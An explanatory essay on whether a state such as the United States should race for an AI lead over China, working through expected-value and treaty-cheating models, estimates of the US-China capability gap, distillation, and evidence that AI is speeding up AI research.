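# Should a state pursue a lead in AI? Expected value, risk aversion and minimax

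## What is a state deciding when it seeks a lead in AI?

A government with a strong artificial intelligence (AI) industry can race, which means speeding up national AI development to be first and accepting less caution. It can also hold back, developing AI only as fast as safety allows, even if someone else gets there sooner. Which option a state should choose has been a prominent political question in the United States since about 2024, with China as the rival nearly everyone has in mind.

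The choice is hard because the government does not know what would follow from either course. Better AI might give a state power over its rivals, or only a somewhat richer economy. The technology's makers might lose control of it. A rival also faces the same choice at the same time. The government can draw on decision theory, which studies how to choose when the outcome is unknown, and game theory, which studies cases where the outcome also depends on what someone else chooses.

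### Lead, first place and dominance

People who speak of "winning the AI race" may have any of three aims in mind. A lead means having more capable AI than any rival, by any margin. It comes in degrees, and a state can lose it one year and regain it the next. Being first means building artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence before any rival does. AGI matches people at most or all cognitive work, while superintelligence greatly exceeds them at nearly all of it. Dominance is an advantage large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power for "complete world domination".

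A state can achieve one of these without the others. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a state might gain its advantage by spreading AGI through its economy, and not by having developed it first. They also argue that superintelligence would bring dominance only under fairly demanding conditions: it would have to produce a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrents. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that being much more powerful than an opponent is still not dominance. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in his judgement it failed in all three. (Those were limited wars, so they are an imperfect guide to a contest between great powers.)

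The distinction between dominance and a general technological advantage matters for policy because it affects how urgent a lead is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a finishing line. Nobody runs a "GDP race", because no level of national income ends the contest. Dominance would end it, but without dominance a state that comes second can catch up, so coming second is much less bad. The argument for haste therefore depends on dominance in a way that the argument for a healthy technology sector does not. Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that the main aim in American politics was still a general technological advantage over China, and they argue that a state can pursue that aim without racing to superintelligence.

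### The case for racing

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* brought the stronger aim into official policy discussion in Washington. Its first key recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security, and its twelve members approved the report unanimously in November 2024. They proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project priority for supplies. Their definition of AGI included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

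The commissioners reasoned that a country that secures a lead in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will tip the balance of power in its favour. In the same report, they put the United States ahead of China in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest argument for seeking a lead in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example of what a technological gap can do is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence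 could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. He believes China could compete by building power and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing its algorithms. He also argues that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, and that a treaty would probably not hold because each side would fear that the other was about to break out of it.

Aschenbrenner makes the danger of losing control part of his case for a lead. He expects that at some critical moment a developer will need to pause for perhaps six months, or spend a large share of its computing power on making its systems trustworthy. A country can do this without falling behind if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. This is a serious argument for having a large lead, but it supports racing only if racing widens the lead. If the rival speeds up in response, both may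 reach that moment sooner with the same two months between them.

The official American position of July 2025 is harder to place. The title of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins "Winning the Race", and President Trump's foreword calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which Asia Times quoted, ties victory to having the largest AI "ecosystem" and says that whoever has it will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. This describes a large lead. The White House's summary of the plan lists 30 policy headings, including faster permits for chip factories and energy infrastructure, an electricity grid that keeps pace with AI, exports of American AI to allies, tighter export controls, and research on making AI systems controllable. None of the headings mentions AGI or superintelligence. On this evidence,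 "dominance" in the plan means something like market leadership with military benefits, not dominance in Bostrom's sense.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions, and Mateusz makes explicit a further one that advocates often leave unstated. Together they come to this:

- AGI, or something comparably powerful, is feasible soon.
- A state that controls it while its rivals do not will gain dominance.
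- The state's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains dominance.
- A rival is already racing, or is likely to.
- Racing remains the state's best option even after one counts the ways in which others will react to it.

Advocates also argue that if AI can cure diseases and raise incomes, it is better to have it earlier. They say researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to control such systems at all. They also argue that AI that does AI research might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation builds a better one, so that a small lead quickly becomes a large one.

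Katzke and Futerman also assume that the states in this argument seek security rather than expansion, with each wanting to stop a rival from dominating it. The advocates mostly describe the motive this way too, though Aschenbrenner would also have the United States use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

### What American and Chinese leaders say in late 2026

President Trump now talks mainly about keeping a lead and refusing to slow down. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026), though he granted that AI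 has "some bad elements" which people must manage carefully.

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". In official American usage, "superintelligence" is therefore now a name for AI in general. When Trump called his country the "world leader in superintelligence" in Shenzhen, he was claiming a lead in AI, not announcing that anyone had built a system far beyond human ability.

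In public, Xi calls for shared control of AI. At the White House in September, he said that AI must always stay under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). He repeated this in Shenzhen, where he asked for joint work against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). In July, he had told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Alongside these remarks, he offers developing countries Chinese help and open-source systems, which is also a bid for influence.

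The US and Chinese governments cooperate a little on AI, and have agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents and on a regular dialogue. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as Reuters reported in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). But on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a warm summit, full of promises to cooperate on AI, that produced no major breakthrough.

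Neither president says in these statements that he is seeking dominance in the strict sense. Speeches are weak evidence of what a government is doing, so judging whether China is racing requires other kinds of evidence.

### Acts, outcomes and values

Decision theorists break a choice into parts. The *acts* are the options, here to race or to hold back. The *states of the world* are the facts that affect the result and that the chooser does not control, such as whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, or whether anybody could keep it under control. A "state" in this sense is not a country. An act and a state of the world together produce an *outcome*.

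Most of the argument about racing can be made with four outcomes: dominance by the state, subordination to a rival that gains dominance, balance, and catastrophe. In balance, no state dominates and no catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe is an outcome ruinous for all sides, such as losing control of an AI system or a war between great powers.

A *value function*, or utility function, assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the state. The unit is arbitrary, as it is for temperature. What matters is the relative size of the gaps, which is whether the step from balance up to dominance is larger or smaller than the step from balance down to subordination. This approach treats a government as a single decision-maker with one set of values, which no real government is.

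How the state should use these numbers depends on what it knows about the probabilities. An insurer has long records of how often houses burn down, but nobody has such records for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that researchers remain divided on when it might arrive and on how likely its makers are to lose control of it. A government can still write down a probability, but two well-informed advisers may give it very different figures, and neither may be able to show that the other is wrong.

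The rival is a different kind of unknown, since it watches what the state does and may race in response. An insurer's expectations, by contrast, don't affect whether a house catches fire. Mateusz cites the precedent of the Manhattan Project, in which the American atomic bomb led the Soviet Union to build its own. A state that asks only how likely China is to race leaves out its own influence on that likelihood.

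Different decision rules suit these kinds of ignorance. An act's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a state following this rule chooses the act with the highest expected value. A risk-averse state prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average result. Under maximin, a state chooses the act whose worst outcome is best, and the same rule is called minimax when outcomes are counted as losses. Regret is how far an act's outcome falls short of what the best available choice would have achieved, and under minimax regret a state chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest.

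Expected value cannot work without probabilities. Maximin and minimax regret can, which is most of their appeal to anyone who distrusts the figures.

### A running example

Suppose two identical states must each decide once whether to race or hold back. The table gives the chances from one state's point of view. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

| What the two states do | Dominance | Balance | Subordination | Catastrophe |
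|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| The state races, the rival holds back | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The state holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Both race | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If only one country races, it is more likely than not to become dominant, but it also exposes both countries to a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 20 per cent and there is no chance of balance.

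Some of the example's assumptions favor one side or the other. It assumes that mutual restraint is certain to produce balance, although slow development can also go wrong and a third country might race. It also leaves out a possibility that Mateusz takes seriously, that both countries race, neither gains dominance, and they settle into a stand-off like the Cold War.

The example's value function is that of a "security-seeking" state, which values dominance at 55, balance at 50, subordination at 10 and catastrophe at 0. This state only slightly prefers dominance to being safe among equals. Moving from balance to dominance gains it 5 points, while falling from balance to subordination loses it 40.

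With these values, a state that went by expected value would be cautious about giving up a certain balance for a chance at dominance. If failure meant subordination, the chance of dominance would have to exceed 8 in 9, because 8/9 × 55 + 1/9 × 10 = 50. If failure meant catastrophe, it would have to exceed 10 in 11. A state that prized dominance for its own sake would assign it a higher value and accept much worse odds.

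## What does expected value recommend?

In the running example, suppose the security-seeking state races while its rival holds back. It has a 60 per cent chance of dominance (worth 55), a 25 per cent chance of balance (worth 50) and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe (worth 0). The expected value of racing is therefore 0.60 × 55 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.15 × 0 = 45.5. The same sum for the other cases gives these results:

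| Expected value for the state | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state races | 45.5 | 26 |
| The state holds back | 50 | 18.5 |

If the state knew what its rival would do, it should do the same. It would gain 4.5 points by holding back if the rival held back, and 7.5 by racing if the rival raced. Usually it doesn't know, so it has to estimate the probability *q* that the rival holds back. Racing is then worth 45.5*q* + 26(1 − *q*), and holding back is worth 50*q* + 18.5(1 − *q*). The two are equal when 4.5*q* = 7.5(1 − *q*), which makes *q* 0.625. The state should race if it thinks *q* is lower than that, and hold back if it thinks *q* is higher.

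At even odds, racing has an expected value of 35.75 and holding back 34.25, so this state should race, though the margin is small. It loses more by holding back when its rival races than by racing when its rival holds back. It would still much rather that nobody raced.

This calculation uses the same *q* for both acts, which is right only if the state's choice cannot influence its rival's. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the rule allows for such influence by using the probability of each outcome given the act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. Suppose the rival would hold back with probability 0.6 if the state held back, but 0.3 if the state raced. With 0.6 for both acts, racing is worth 37.7 and holding back 37.4. Using 0.3 for racing lowers its value to about 31.9, so holding back has the higher expected value.

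### A model of breaking an agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a similar calculation for a state that has agreed to hold back and is deciding whether to cheat. Their paper is mainly about a proposed security device for AI chips that would let countries prove to one another how they use the chips. They model this choice to test the objection, raised by Aschenbrenner and others, that no AI treaty would last.

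In the model, two major powers have an agreement, and each can either keep it or secretly break it. When one side detects a breach it abandons the agreement too, and both race without restrictions. The race ends in dominance for one of them or in a catastrophe for both. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of balance, which lasts as long as both sides keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
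- U(W) is the value of winning the race, meaning dominance without a catastrophe. A U(W) of 2 makes dominance worth twice as much as balance.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, which here also covers catastrophic misuse of AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race, if there is no catastrophe, given that it was the first to break the agreement. It is close to 0.5 if the rival notices quickly, and higher if the cheat can build a long lead first.

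Both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. After a breach, then, only winning adds anything to the sum, and the expected value of breaking the agreement is

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D).

Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so breaking it pays only if this product exceeds 1.

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to put U(W) at no more than 1.5 and P(doom) at no less than 0.1. At those limits, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D), or 1.35 × P(W|D), which exceeds 1 only if the chance of winning is above 0.74. A government would need odds of almost three to one in its favour before cheating made sense. They think a good verification system would catch cheats too quickly for any government to expect such odds.

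The result depends heavily on U(W), the utility of dominance. Decision theorists interpret a figure like 1.5 by finding a gamble that the state would consider exactly as good as a secure balance, which has a utility of 1. If U(W) is 1.5, that gamble is a two-in-three chance of dominance, with defeat or catastrophe otherwise, because 2/3 × 1.5 = 1. If U(W) is 5, the chance of dominance need only be one in five.

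| U(W) | Chance of dominance that the state finds as good as a sure balance | Chance of winning above which cheating pays, if P(doom) is 0.1 | P(doom) above which cheating never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

If U(W) is 2, cheating is worthwhile for a state with only slightly better than even odds of winning. If U(W) is 5, even a state that expects to lose the race might start one.

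The last column gives the P(doom) above which even certain victory would not justify a race. If P(W|D) is 1, breaking the agreement is worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is less than the 1 from keeping it whenever P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print this condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from their own inequality and matches the correct condition only when U(W) is 2. The difference matters most when U(W) is large. If U(W) is 5 and P(doom) is 0.3, the printed condition implies that no state would break the agreement, but a state that was sure of winning would get 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it.

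Even the corrected threshold is probably too firm. Aarne and Petrie observe that a state with an overwhelming chance of winning could give up some of its advantage to make its own development safer. That would lower P(doom) until cheating again had the higher expected value.

Aarne and Petrie also use the model to compare two kinds of agreement, and expect those based on verification to be more stable than those enforced by the chips. If states only verify each other's compliance, each keeps chips it can use to race as soon as it detects a breach, so cheating gains little. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that gets around the limits on its own chips may get far ahead while its rival's chips are still limited.

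A state that is already ahead is harder to bring into any agreement. With a U(W) of 1.5 and an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would do better to stay out unless P(doom) exceeded about 0.17. The weaker side might still persuade it to join by offering concessions, which would make the agreement worth more to the leader.

Aarne and Petrie's stability test compares cheating with a balance that is certain to last, so it covers only the column of the running example in which the rival holds back. A state may also fear that its rival will cheat first. Suppose the first to cheat wins 70 per cent of the races that avoid catastrophe, with U(W) and P(doom) still at 1.5 and 0.1. Cheating is then worth 1.35 × 0.7, or about 0.95, so the agreement passes the test. But a state whose rival cheats first is left with 1.35 × 0.3, or about 0.41. If both cheat at once and have equal chances, each gets about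 0.68. On these figures, although the agreement passes the test, a state should keep it only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that its rival will do the same.

### How much depends on guesses

The model assumes that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, but states would probably rather lose to other people than have AI destroy them. Aarne and Petrie count this assumption among the model's most important limitations, and they expect that correcting it would make cheating somewhat more tempting in some cases.

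The correction can lower or raise the chance of winning needed to justify cheating. Suppose defeat is halfway between balance and catastrophe. If we leave catastrophe at 0, balance at 1 and dominance at 1.5, and raise defeat to 0.5, the required chance falls from 0.74 to 0.61, because a cheat who loses the race now gets something of value. If we instead leave defeat at 0 and lower catastrophe to −1, the required chance rises to 0.81, because catastrophe is now worse. Both versions put dominance at 1.5, but they describe different preferences. The step from balance up to dominance is half as large as the drop from balance to catastrophe in the first version, and a quarter as large in the second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is closer to the second version, as it sets the value of winning at 1 and allows the harm from a loss of control to be greater than 1.

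In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses different payoffs and gets a different answer. Each country gets 1 for surviving and a further 4 for having strategic control, which the two share equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

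A mutual pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Advancing while the rival pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. If both advance, each gets 1.0, and a country that pauses while its rival advances gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses or advances.

Monitoring lowers the expected value of cheating. If the rival discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to lower the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as complying. That is a low requirement, but meeting it deters only a government that decides by expected value, because a cheat would still have a 68 per cent chance of avoiding timely discovery.

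Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, yet the answer depends on these guesses. Suppose control were worth 1 instead of 4, and nothing else changed. Against a rival that pauses, pausing would be worth 1.15 and advancing 0.8. Against a rival that advances, pausing would be worth 0.6 and advancing 0.1. Each country would then do better by pausing whatever the other did, even without monitoring.

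The running example is also sensitive to differences in a government's values that are too small for anyone to measure. Raising the value of dominance from 55 to 60 moves the break-even chance of restraint from 0.625 to 0.86.

The arithmetic is still useful because it shows where people disagree. If two advisers accept Gan's other figures but disagree about racing, they must disagree about survival or control, and they can argue about that directly. But a recommendation deserves little confidence if a slight change in a guess would reverse it, even when the arithmetic is exact.

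### Why average at all when the choice comes only once?

An insurer can easily justify maximizing expected value because, by the law of large numbers, its average result over thousands of policies will almost certainly be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that this argument is weak for many important decisions, because people make some choices only once or a few times, and the result of one may affect the next. Racing for superintelligence has both features, so a country that suffers a catastrophe can't make up for it by doing better in later races.

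The standard defence of expected value does not rely on repetition. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern listed four conditions on a person's preferences among gambles:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two options, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
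- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B with some probability, and C otherwise, is at least as good as one that gives A with the same probability, and C otherwise.

They proved that anyone who meets these four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some value function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Someone who rejects expected value must therefore reject at least one of the conditions. Rejecting *transitivity*, for example, can cost money. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes such theorems as the most compelling arguments for maximising expected value.

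Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the chooser knows the probabilities, as in roulette. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption and considered gambles on events that come without probabilities, such as whether a rival will race. Someone who would rather bet on the rival holding back than on it racing, for the same prize, evidently thinks restraint more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet six conditions, they choose as if maximising expected value with one particular set of probabilities. The best known condition, the "sure-thing principle", is much like *independence*. Under this principle, a chooser comparing two acts can ignore any event in which both have the same result. On this view, a government that says it has no probabilities for superintelligence still chooses as if it had some, provided that its preferences meet Savage's conditions.

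These theorems are about consistency, and a consistent government can still be badly wrong. One government could put P(doom) at 0.001 and another at 0.5, and both could meet every condition. An agent whose choices can be described as maximising expected value also may not have the beliefs and values in that description. As several philosophers have pointed out, other descriptions would fit the same choices.

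People also dispute the conditions. *Completeness* is hard for a government to meet when its ministries want different things. *Continuity* implies that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting for a gain. Some people deny this when the outcome is death, but the Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

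The most famous objection to *independence* comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, when the remaining tickets pay nothing. The only difference between the two choices is that 66 tickets pay $2,400 under either option in the first and nothing under either option in the second, so *independence* requires the same preference in both. Defenders of the rule call this pattern of preferences a mistake. Others reply that certainty has value in itself, and a government that already has a secure balance might well agree.

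### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Under the expected-value rule, almost any gamble is worth taking if the prize is large enough. Suppose, in Aarne and Petrie's model, that a race would end in catastrophe 90% of the time and that a state that cheats would win 1% of the remaining races. Its overall chance of dominance would be one in a thousand, so by this rule it should still break the agreement if it values dominance more than 1,000 times as much as balance.

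Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid conclusions like this. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a less than one in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life, and dies that night.

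"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory of how to value gambles must do one of three strange things. It can be "reckless" and give up any sure good for a tiny chance of something vast. It can be "timid" and sometimes refuse a slight extra risk no matter how much larger the prize becomes. Or it can abandon *transitivity*. The expected-value rule is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

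Philosophers disagree about which to accept. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues for taking the long shot because the alternatives have even odder results, such as making today's best choice depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues instead that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when it leads to paradox.

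How a government should treat an enormous U(W) depends largely on where the number came from. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish two ways of understanding value. On the first, there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another, regardless of anyone's attitude to gambling. An adviser might then count the resources or future lives that dominance would secure and arrive at a U(W) in the millions. On the second, the numbers only summarise which gambles are worth taking. A U(W) of 1,000 then means that the government would exchange a secure balance for a one-in-a-thousand chance of dominance and a 999-in-a-thousand chance of ruin. A cabinet is very unlikely to agree to that, and if it would not, its U(W) is below 1,000.

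Very large losses cause the same trouble as very large prizes. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, raises the problem for both and asks whether people should make significant sacrifices to reduce the chance of an extreme disaster ever so slightly. One adviser could assign extinction a value so low that the smallest chance of it ruled out racing, and another could do the same with permanent subordination to rule out holding back. Before relying on either value, a government can work out what gamble it implies and ask whether it would accept that gamble.

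## How likely is a leading state to gain dominance?

In the running example, a state that races alone has a 60 per cent chance of dominance. Estimates of that chance strongly affect the advice a government receives. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises in which the research organisation RAND asked participants to advise an American president on an imagined Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

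### Five conditions

A leading state that seeks dominance through superior AI must meet five conditions:

1. It is the first to build superintelligence, or whatever level of AI dominance requires.
2. It keeps control of the system.
3. The system is able to make it strong enough to impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.
4. It reaches that strength before its rivals catch up.
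5. Its rivals do not stop it by force or sabotage.

The chance of dominance is the product of the five probabilities, as long as each is the probability that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. Even if each condition has a 90 per cent chance, the product is only 0.59, about the figure in the running example. At 80 per cent each it is 0.33, and at 50 per cent it is 0.03.

The table gives invented figures for two advisers. Both think that racing would give the state an 80 per cent chance of being first, and they agree about control, but they disagree about most of the other figures.

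| Condition | Sceptic: hold back | Sceptic: race | Advocate: hold back | Advocate: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to build it | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Keeps control | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Strength is achievable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Before rivals catch up | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rivals do not stop it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Chance of dominance** | **0.09** | **0.10** | **0.20** | **0.47** |

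Nobody can estimate these figures to within 0.1, and the product is very sensitive to changes of that size. Raising all five of the sceptic's figures for racing by 0.1 would make the chance of dominance 20 per cent, and lowering them all by 0.1 would make it 4 per cent.

Multiplying can also make the answer too low, because some of the conditions share a cause. Suppose the sceptic thinks there are even odds that AI will improve itself very fast. If it does, the third and fourth conditions each have a probability of 0.9, and if it doesn't, each has a probability of 0.1. Each averages 0.5, so multiplying them gives 0.25. But the chance that both hold is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.41, because fast progress makes both likely. With that correction, the sceptic's chance of dominance from racing rises from 10 to 16 per cent. The list also leaves out the possibility of a state coming second and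 still pulling ahead by putting AI to use faster.

### What racing adds

The decision depends less on how likely dominance is than on how much racing raises that probability. A state with a 90 per cent chance of dominance whether or not it races would gain nothing by racing, while one that could raise its chance from 0 to 20 per cent might gain a lot. In the table, racing adds 27 percentage points on the advocate's estimates and only one on the sceptic's. The sceptic thinks that racing makes the state more likely to be first and to stay ahead, but also more likely to lose control and to provoke its rivals, and that these effects nearly cancel.

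The value of a higher chance of dominance also depends on which outcome becomes less likely. With the values in the running example, moving one percentage point of probability from balance to dominance is worth 0.05 points to the state, while moving it from subordination to dominance is worth 0.45, nine times as much. Racing is therefore much more attractive to a state whose rival would otherwise become dominant. The running example assumes for simplicity that a state that holds back has no chance of dominance, but a state with a large enough lead might keep some chance even at a cautious pace.

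### How far ahead is the United States?

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single index of AI capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Government tests in 2026 gave similar figures but opposite trends. In May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind, and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed a steady gap, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing. It estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone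 can download and run, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to nine months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. The gap in time could still be several months, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

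Positions also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July but ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)).

General scores may understate the gap between models in skills with military uses. British and American government testers used a benchmark to measure how far models could get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American models achieved the most serious kind of attack in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

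Most of these comparisons also count only released models. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead. It also cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

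### Copying and theft

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. It thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, The Korea Times reported.

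ChinaTalk calls the wider pattern "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese laboratories can also adopt techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy training materials a few months later, when they are much cheaper. The article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of these benefits.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning does less to protect a model's programming skill, because customers still see the code it writes and many of the steps it takes, and a copier can train on both.

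Stealing a model would close the gap faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would withstand a determined attack by a major state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they are very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. However, a state that stole a model would also need chips to run and improve it, and China has far fewer chips than the United States.

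All this affects how much racing adds to the chance of being first. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that Americans should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk suggests the gap might shrink less than people expect. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months' worth of models to learn from, so the gap might barely change.

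Cutting computing power would shrink the lead more, but perhaps not eliminate it. Suppose the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio in computing power, so that each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it produces the 13-month lead that IFP calculates, each doubling adds just over three months. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their lead would fall to just under ten months. These figures are rough, and there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. But if the figures are about right, the advocate in the table is too pessimistic in thinking that holding back would cut the chance of being first from 0.8 to 0.3.

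American politicians may not find this reassuring. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. None of them had a clear answer.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI could build better AI with little human help. The most detailed evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and found that its models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

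The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Employees using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Overall progress only about doubled, which suggests that they overestimated the effect or that their own output was not the main limit on progress. Human researchers still direct the work.

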